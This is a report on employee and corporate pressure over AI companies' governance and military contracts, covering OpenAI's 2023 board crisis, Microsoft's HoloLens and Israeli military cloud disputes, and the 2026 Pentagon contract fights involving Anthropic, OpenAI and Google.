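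Yet both Sutskever and Murati had signed the staff letter. Murati signed first, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Sutskever testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. According to a Business Insider report reposted by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

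By Monday, staff were choosing between Altman's return and the likely break-up of the company. Someone who distrusted Altman could reasonably prefer his return, so the 747 signatures on the letter are poor evidence of what staff thought about his honesty or the original decision to remove him.

### How binding the change was

Altman's return easily passes the test of conduct, and he was still chief executive three years later. It was not legally enforceable, since staff had no contract that guaranteed his job and the new directors could have dismissed him the next morning. But those directors owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back. The result lasted mainly because OpenAI's staff had replaced most of the decision-makers, whereas the Maven protesters had left Google's in place, free to revise the AI Principles later.

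By May 2026 the nonprofit board had eight members, including Altman, and all but one also sat on the for-profit company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The nonprofit therefore still had formal power over management, but exercised it through almost the same people who sat on the company's board.

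### Correction or loss of oversight

There is a good case that staff corrected a badly handled decision. The directors gave their chosen successor less than a day's notice, offered no explanation that satisfied her colleagues, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Employees could see that the company was collapsing, even though they could not evaluate the evidence the board withheld. A mass move to Microsoft would have put OpenAI's researchers outside the control of any nonprofit board. If the aim was to keep advanced AI under the control of people with a duty to the public, bringing Altman back may have been better than letting everyone leave.

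On another reading, employees disabled the board that was meant to restrain the company, and made money by doing so. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Employees and investors had signed an agreement that the charter "always comes first", even if their own stakes lost value. Most staff also had no way of knowing what Altman had told the directors, which was part of the complaint against him. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, many staff heard Altman's account first. The board never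 gave them a detailed account of its own.

These readings are compatible. The directors' poor handling of the dismissal explains why staff revolted, but it doesn't show that the directors' concerns were wrong. Correcting the mistake also didn't require a new board whose members Altman had discussed with Microsoft. A public explanation and an investigation under the existing directors might have been enough, although by Monday few employees would have trusted those directors to run an investigation.

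Later events give some support to the worry about oversight. Campbell testified that the incoming directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved both of its long-term safety teams. Nobody knows whether the old board would have kept the teams. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves (Fortune (2024)).

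The episode is a problem for anyone who hopes employees will act as a safety check on AI companies. Employees can use the threat of a mass walkout just as effectively to weaken oversight as to demand more of it. In November 2023 the threat was also far stronger because executives, investors and Microsoft wanted Altman back too. Employees who wanted to slow down a profitable product would face opposition from most of those groups, and would probably struggle to find a company willing to spend $25 billion on hiring them all. Dario and Daniela Amodei found backers when they left OpenAI in December 2020 to start Anthropic, but most of their colleagues stayed, and OpenAI carried on without them.

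## Microsoft and its military customers, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's staff have never threatened to leave in numbers close to OpenAI's. In 2019 some of them asked the company to cancel a contract to build headsets for the US Army, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused within days. From 2024 employees campaigned against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, and in September 2025 the company disabled some of the services one Israeli unit was using. The second campaign was larger and much more disruptive, but that is probably not the main reason it got a different result.

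### The HoloLens letter

In November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a combat version of HoloLens, a headset that lays computer graphics over the wearer's view. CNN (2019) reported that the Army wanted "increased lethality, mobility and situational awareness" and that Microsoft could eventually supply more than 100,000 headsets.

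A small group of employees published a letter of protest on Friday 22 February 2019, two days before Nadella launched a new HoloLens in Barcelona. The signatories made three demands, according to the full text in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*:

- cancel the IVAS contract
- stop developing weapons technology, and publish an acceptable use policy that makes this clear
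- appoint an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce that policy

An outside board with real power would have provided the enforcement that Google's AI Principles lacked. Microsoft already had an internal AI ethics review board, AETHER, but top executives sat on it, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army*.

Before the letter was written, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that employees who didn't want to work on a project could look for another job within the company. The signatories replied that a transfer doesn't help people who don't know what they are building. Engineers had worked on HoloLens believing that it would help surgeons and architects, and the Army contract came later. Their reply points to a general weakness of work refusal, since an engineer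 can refuse to work on a drone project but can't control how a general-purpose product is later used.

The organisers said the letter had just over 50 signatures on the first day and more than 250 by the Monday. The Register's *Microsoft 'welcomes dialog' over HoloLens use by the military* (2019) compared this with Microsoft's 131,000 employees and the 3,000 people who had signed Google's letter. Microsoft's signatories made up about 0.2% of its workforce, while Google's eventually reached about 5% of full-time staff. The Microsoft letter said its signatories "refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression", but it was unclear whether any of them worked on HoloLens. If none did, the company would not have lost any work on the project through their refusal.

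Management had also decided its position in advance. In an October 2018 post, Smith argued that the people who defend the United States should have the best technology, and that a company which left the military market would have less say in how the technology was used. Nadella told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He added that the decision was "not about 50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people". This is a serious argument against letting staff choose a government's suppliers, but it doesn't address the complaint that engineers had not known what their work was for. Microsoft could have resolved that complaint without cancelling anything.

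Microsoft kept the contract for six more years, and the contract's potential value rose to $22 billion. The Army bought 10,000 early headsets, which reportedly gave some users headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand the contract to Anduril, a defence company. The Army agreed in April and then abandoned the headset, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft hands over US Army's IVAS program to Anduril* attributes the handover to delays, hardware problems, obstruction in Congress and soldiers' complaints. Soldiers feeling sick probably did more to end Microsoft's role than the employees' letter.

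### The campaign over Israel

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, more than 1,000 Microsoft employees signed a petition asking the company to call for a ceasefire, according to a later petition, No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*. That November, the company stopped staff from posting in the message-board channel that reached all 400,000 employees and vendors. By mid-2024, some organisers had shifted their focus from Microsoft's public statements to its contracts, according to AURDIP's *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza*. They formed No Azure for Apartheid, named after Azure, the company's cloud computing platform.

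Microsoft fired two of the group's members, Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, after a vigil in October 2024. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen employees then asked on an internal forum whether the company was breaking its own principles.

The protests became more disruptive on 4 April 2025, at the company's fiftieth anniversary event. Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer, interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, and accused him of selling "AI weapons to the Israeli military", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-Israel Microsoft employee fired after disrupting Microsoft anniversary event*. Her colleague Vaniya Agrawal disrupted a panel that included Nadella and Bill Gates. Microsoft fired both women. Organisers said in ScheerPost's *Meet the fired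 Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (2025) that within weeks the number of employees who had signed the internal petition had doubled, and dozens of staff had contacted the campaign about wanting to quit.

In May, Microsoft publicly acknowledged, apparently for the first time, that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war. According to Fortune, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. By then, staff had been campaigning against the contracts for about a year, and at least four had lost their jobs. Their campaign had helped prompt the acknowledgment, but Microsoft had announced no change to what it sold.

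### The intercepted calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit had a "customised and segregated area" of the platform, where its officers could replay and analyse millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, but it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the military had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

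Microsoft announced a review nine days after the article appeared and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Protesters camped at the company's headquarters in Redmond. On 26 August police arrested seven people, including current and former employees, who had occupied Smith's office, according to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025). PC Gamer's *Protestors occupy Microsoft president's office* reported that the group now demanded, among other things, that Microsoft cut all ties with Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. Microsoft fired four employees over the August protests, according to LeadDev's *Why did Microsoft just fire employee protesters?* (2025).

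On 25 September, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled "a set of services to a unit within the Israel Ministry of Defense". The reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

### What Microsoft cut and what it kept

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. In May 2026 the EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that the company had still not said exactly which services it suspended.

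Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI tools such as translation, and to help the Israeli government defend its networks. The military also controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the unit from moving the same surveillance to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military.

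An official would have reason to play down the loss, but the unit did have an alternative. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft's decision may therefore have changed only which company stored the Palestinians' recorded calls. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

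### Why Microsoft acted

Smith presented the decision as enforcing an existing rule. Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he said the company had applied that principle in every country for more than two decades. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft could not get because it does not look at customers' data. The reviewers had relied on the company's own financial records, documents and messages.

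The timing supports his emphasis on the newspaper. A year of petitions, disruptions and dismissals had not changed what Microsoft sold, but the company ordered a review nine days after the article and disabled the services within another six weeks. The encampment and the sit-in cannot have prompted the review, because they came after it began, but they may have made it harder for Microsoft to let the review stall or to publish a vague result.

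But Smith also had a motive to leave the protesters out of his account, since crediting people Microsoft had just fired would have encouraged others to occupy offices. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account, published in June 2026, does mention concerns from employees, shareholders and the public alongside the press reports.

Staff may have contributed more through leaks than through protest. The Guardian had internal Microsoft documents, which someone with access must have passed on. That person has not been publicly identified, but if it was an employee, the leak achieved in weeks what open campaigning had not.

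There is less reason to credit investors. Some shareholders were demanding more transparency, but in December 2025 a majority rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess its human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). The vote came after the cut, so it cannot show how worried management was in August, but it suggests that investors would not have forced the company to act. Legal exposure in Europe may have mattered more, because the recordings were on servers there. The Israeli business daily Globes reported that the military's possible breaches of Microsoft's terms could create legal and regulatory risks there.

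The terms of service could not have led to the decision on their own. They already applied to the Israeli ministry in May 2025, when Microsoft (2025) cited them in its statement about Gaza, but made no difference until reporters found evidence of a breach. Microsoft could then act on the terms without taking a side in the war or conceding that employees could choose its customers. The terms also limited what the campaign could win. The ministry's use of Windows did not break any ban on mass surveillance, so staff could not use the rule to support their demand to end the whole relationship.

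This also helps explain the refusal in 2019. The Army planned to use the headsets for combat, which was the contract's purpose, so there was no misuse to expose. The HoloLens signatories demanded that Microsoft adopt a policy against weapons work, which the contract would have violated.

### Project Nimbus

Google faced a similar campaign but made no comparable cut. In April 2021 the Israeli government announced Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide it with cloud computing and AI. Employees of both companies condemned the deal in an anonymous letter that year, and the campaign No Tech for Apartheid grew out of it. The workers argued that the technology was likely to be used for violence because the project had so little oversight. The contract continued after Google fired the 28 sit-in protesters in April 2024.

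Microsoft also fired at least eight protesters between October 2024 and September 2025, some for disrupting its events or occupying Smith's office. US labour law protects some workplace protest, but neither company treated these actions as protected. Management's tolerance for protesters therefore does not explain why Microsoft cut a service and Google did not.

The contracts differed more. The Nimbus agreement apparently bars Google and Amazon from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government, even if a use might conflict with their usual terms. They also agreed to build data centres in Israel so that foreign regulators could not reach government and security data. Microsoft had no such agreement and sold to the ministry on standard commercial terms. It kept much of the military's data in the Netherlands.

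Google may therefore have had no right to do what Microsoft did, however many employees objected. There is much less point in pressuring a supplier whose contract bars it from refusing service or includes the anti-cancellation clauses that Abdalla describes. The comparison is limited because the Google protesters wanted to end an entire contract, while Microsoft disabled services to one unit. A detailed exposé of a single unit's use of Google's cloud might have led Google to make some concession too.

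### The inquiry's aftermath

In May 2026 Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after the company investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. The investigators wanted to know whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about what the military was doing. Several governance managers had also left, and Microsoft's French office took temporary charge of the subsidiary.

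Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Sources told Davies and Abraham that the inquiry had examined how some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military. Some of the employees best placed to notice a breach may therefore have been among the least willing to report it, and most of the protesters in Redmond probably had no access to the evidence.

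Microsoft closed the inquiry in June and said the factual findings had not changed. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, a review of how it manages foreign security clearances, and periodic reviews of its use policies when political conditions change. It also promised staff more guidance on those policies. Employees could already report suspected misuse anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. This lets objectors pass on evidence without going to a newspaper, but a Microsoft team decides what to do with it. The measures did not include the external board that the HoloLens signatories wanted in 2019.

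The decision to disable the services thus still stood after the inquiry, but Microsoft alone decides whether to keep enforcing its terms. The employees are not parties to the contract with the ministry and cannot compel the company to keep the services off. In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

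The customer may meet part of that demand itself. Globes reported that the ministry wants a smaller contract when it renews with Microsoft at the end of 2026, and its technology units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Microsoft would then mostly supply simpler products such as desktop software, while Amazon and Google would handle the more sensitive work, which they may have less freedom to refuse.

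## OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract, 2026

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because its terms of service already banned mass surveillance of civilians. In late 2025 the Pentagon began trying to remove similar limits from its AI contracts. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. The deal dismayed some OpenAI staff, and three days later the company said it was adding stricter terms.

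### The standoff over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic set looser rules for the military than for its commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

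Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and he offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He added that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

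Amodei replied publicly on Thursday that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

Hegseth based his designations of Anthropic on two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract language, saying "we are very close here".

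On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

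### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows why the dispute mattered to employees outside Anthropic. The company's refusal would matter much less to the Pentagon if Google or OpenAI supplied similar models without the same limits. By the day of the deadline, staff at those two companies were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided".

The signatories asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They believed officials were exploiting each company's fear that its rival would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as writing that this tactic "only works if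 none of us know where the others stand".

The number of signatures grew quickly. An early count in The Decoder was 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, which fits the total of more than 200 that Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gave on 27 February. By 28 February the letter had 573 signatures from current Google employees and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that employees of both companies had also backed Anthropic in an amicus brief.

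The letter put little pressure on OpenAI. In 2023, when the company was much smaller, 747 employees had threatened to leave unless Altman returned. The 93 who signed this time made an appeal without threatening to resign. Their idea was reasonable, since a company is less likely to give in if it expects its rival to hold firm. But employees could only tell one another what they thought, not commit their employers to anything.

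OpenAI announced its deal that same Friday, and Google later signed a classified contract of its own. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, said the companies had "let the administration play them off against one another". OpenAI denied that it had given in, saying that its contract kept both of Anthropic's red lines and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Whether OpenAI had done what the letter asked therefore depended on the contract's wording.

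### From the staff meeting to the new clauses

Altman described the deal to employees as a potential agreement at a company-wide meeting on the afternoon of Friday 27 February, just after Trump's order. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would build and control its own "safety stack", the layer of technical and human controls between the model and its users, and that the government would not force OpenAI to make the model comply if it refused a task. He added that the models would run only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones, and that the Pentagon was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract.

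One of OpenAI's national security executives blamed the breakdown with Anthropic partly on Amodei, whose blog posts had upset the department. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for leaders, although executives seemed to accept that governments will spy on their adversaries. A few hours later Altman announced on X that the deal was done. Employees had learned of it before the public did, but too late to influence it.

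On Saturday OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the contract had stronger guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Several researchers were not persuaded. Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, later said the original wording had left open "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance", as quoted by TechRadar. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions from the public on X.

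Some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time. Protesters chalked criticism of the deal on the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March, in an internal post that he then shared publicly, he told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, but the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). He also set out new language on surveillance.

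The changes did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics. She resigned on 7 March, five days after the new clauses appeared. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but said that the surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She objected mainly to the decision process, because the company had announced a deal before defining the guardrails. Altman had already conceded much of this. OpenAI's published account of the contract lists no change after 2 March, so her resignation, the most prominent over the deal, seems to have led to no further amendments.

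### Whether the two sides signed

Altman wrote in his post, "We are going to amend our deal to add this language," as quoted by Townhall. OpenAI was more definite on its website, where it described the changes as something the two sides had worked together to add. But on 3 March, people familiar with the deal said that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language without formally signing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Accounts also differed on which contract was being changed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) described the changes as a revision of a one-year contract OpenAI won in June 2025, while OpenAI presented the classified work as a new agreement.

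In September, The Intercept (2026) published Pentagon contract papers that it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, including a contract that covered OpenAI's models on classified networks. A heavily redacted document showed that the military wanted a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would rarely decline a request. This seems to conflict with what Altman had told staff in February about the model being allowed to refuse requests.

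OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the language, and that "the final executed agreement does not include it", according to The Intercept (2026). The news site had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was labeled a draft.

OpenAI's answer implies that the two sides signed a final agreement at some point. That agreement probably contains the clauses of 2 March, because OpenAI has publicly described them as part of the deal and the Pentagon has not contradicted it. However, the answer does not confirm this, and nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon has seen a signed text that includes them.

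### What the clauses changed

The new language was an addition, so the original terms stayed in place, including permission to use the models "for all lawful purposes". The published texts compare as follows:

| Subject | Text of 28 February | Changes of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
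| Commercially acquired data | No mention | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans by buying or using such data |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work must comply with listed laws and directives | The Pentagon affirms that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a further agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change |

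The original surveillance clause was weak because almost any official monitoring has some constraint on it. An agency that followed an internal procedure could have said its monitoring was not "unconstrained". The new clause removes that argument but introduces the word "intentionally". American agencies that target a foreigner abroad also collect the messages of Americans who write to that person, and they treat this collection as incidental. Under the new wording, they could argue that an AI search of these messages was not intentional surveillance of Americans.

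The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". A lawyer for OpenAI could read the clause as an independent ban that agrees with the law, while a lawyer for the Pentagon could read it as forbidding only what the listed laws already forbid, in which case it would add very little.

The clearest gain was protection for data that companies sell. Government agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand the same information. The February text protected only "private information", which might have left all of this available for analysis. The March text explicitly covers "commercially acquired" information. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees, and the issue was one of the main obstacles in its failed talks. OpenAI therefore appears to have obtained, after signing, a protection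 that Anthropic had been unable to negotiate.

OpenAI's limits on intelligence work were less firm than they sounded. Over the weekend Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had told Brown that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering, according to Fortune (2026). She later said that the agreement excluded the NSA and two other defence intelligence agencies. But the two new clauses OpenAI published do not contain this exclusion. The company says the Pentagon "affirmed" it, and a later modification could lift it. Mulligan also said that OpenAI might work with the NSA in future if suitable safeguards were in place, according to the San Antonio Observer.

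The amendment did not change the terms on weapons. The contract forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement prevents the model from powering fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. The arrangement does make it hard to use the model in a drone that has lost its connection. It is less clear why it would stop a connected system from sending images to the cloud and acting on the answer, although OpenAI's own controls might.

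The amendment's new protections apply only to Americans. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the "biggest losers" were ordinary people and civilians in conflict zones. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 had been worried about the people the drones flew over, and the amendment adds no protections for those people.

### Who could hold the Pentagon to the terms

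Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" and noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce it. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the terms were broken, which is the usual remedy.

To use that remedy, OpenAI would first have to discover a breach. It is better placed to do so than Anthropic, which could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, uses classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests) and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the government. These measures could catch an analyst who openly asked for a file on an American protester, but they would be less likely to catch one who submitted a batch of location records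 without mentioning their origin or purpose.

OpenAI would then have to be willing to act. Anthropic's experience suggests that ending the contract could be very expensive, since Anthropic estimated its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars. A supplier that ended a contract over a proven breach would have a better legal case than one that refused new terms. But its managers would still know that the government had punished a competitor over the same two issues, and that an appeals court had let one of the penalties stand.

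OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extracts do not obviously support this. They give a date for the weapons directive, but they cite the main surveillance statutes by the years in their titles, and Congress has amended those statutes many times since. Another clause might fix the law as of 2026, but OpenAI has not published one.

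Some OpenAI employees and outside analysts proposed settling such questions by having independent lawyers read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. The request was modest because it would have left the decision with management and could have kept classified details secret. The employees were arguing about extracts chosen by the company, a basic weakness in their position that the review would have addressed. Six months later, outsiders still had only those extracts and the redacted papers from the lawsuit.

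Brown thought the revised wording answered his questions but said that people "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". Under the amendment, they still largely have to rely on that trust for enforcement. OpenAI can choose whether to enforce the clauses against the Pentagon, and the two sides can agree to change them. Neither employees nor the Americans whose data the clauses protect have a right to invoke them.

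### Staff pressure and customer pressure

Employees and customers objected during the same three days, so the timing does not show which group influenced Altman. The Decoder cited both in explaining why OpenAI changed course. OpenAI also faced other pressures. Outside lawyers and journalists had criticized the contract's wording in detail, and sources told Axios that the deal could fall through unless the two sides addressed concerns about domestic surveillance.

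The content of the changes is more informative. Customers who cancelled their subscriptions were making what Hirschman called a silent exit, which could not have shown OpenAI which clauses to change. Brown and other critics had raised specific problems, including new but legal forms of surveillance and the role of the intelligence agencies, and the amendment addressed both. Customers may well have made the matter urgent, while staff and outside experts identified what to change. However, outside critics were making the same points in public, so some of those changes might have happened without any objection from employees.

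It is hard to say how much business OpenAI lost, because Claude's App Store ranking reflects downloads of Claude, and many of those users may have kept using ChatGPT. There is also no sign that many employees were about to leave. Altman did address his apology to staff before publishing it, which suggests he cared about their reaction, though he may also have been using a familiar way to release a public statement.

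The Pentagon gave up little by making the concession, whoever deserves the credit for it. Officials maintained that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that they had no plans for it, so the promise ruled out nothing they admitted to wanting. One told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon also had good reason to keep OpenAI, because it had just cut off Anthropic, until then the only large commercial AI developer with models approved for its use.

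### Whether companies should have a say

Hegseth argued against Anthropic mainly on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. After an early ruling in the government's favour, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said that military authority did not belong to "a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Nadella had defended Microsoft's headset contract on similar grounds in 2019.

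The argument has force beyond this administration. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss Amodei or the 93 people at OpenAI who signed a letter. If every supplier attached its own conditions, the rules of war would depend partly on which company won the contract. People who are glad that Anthropic resisted surveillance might feel differently about a company that refused to let its software help defend an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Altman made a related criticism, apparently of Anthropic, when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power.

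Part of the reply to Hegseth's argument is that declining to sell something is different from governing. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. The department had also used Claude under the restrictions for months before it asked Anthropic to remove them, so Anthropic did not impose them by surprise in the middle of a war. Hegseth's argument would be much stronger if Anthropic could interrupt an operation. Michael claimed that the company had wanted officials to call for permission before making an exception to one of its red lines. But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

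Hegseth's argument also depends heavily on the word "lawful". Congress wrote most surveillance law before software could combine millions of people's purchases and movements into individual profiles. Much of what AI now makes possible is legal because no legislature has considered it, which is weaker democratic approval than a vote. The administration also spoke for only one branch of government. Congress could forbid these uses or expressly authorise them, and if it authorised them, a company that kept refusing would have a harder case to make.

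Employees have even less claim than executives to speak for the public, but the signatories were only asking their own employers not to sell the military two things, not asking to make decisions for it. A citizen who declines to build a surveillance system leaves the government free to hire someone else, as long as others can do the work. The objection that employees don't speak for the public is stronger when a few companies hold nearly all the relevant skill, because a joint refusal could then deny an elected government something it cannot get elsewhere. "We Will Not Be Divided" sought that kind of joint refusal.

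OpenAI says its contract limits would survive a change in the law. If that is right, the Pentagon has agreed that a supplier may forbid uses even if Congress later makes them legal, which is very close to the veto that Hegseth said he would never accept from Anthropic. If OpenAI is wrong, the limits last only as long as the current rules do, and its employees got less than the company told them they had.

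## Google signs a classified Pentagon contract over staff objections, 2026

Most of the people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" worked at Google. On 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, news outlets reported that Google had signed one too. It allowed the Pentagon to use Google's AI models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose" and gave Google no right to veto lawful uses.

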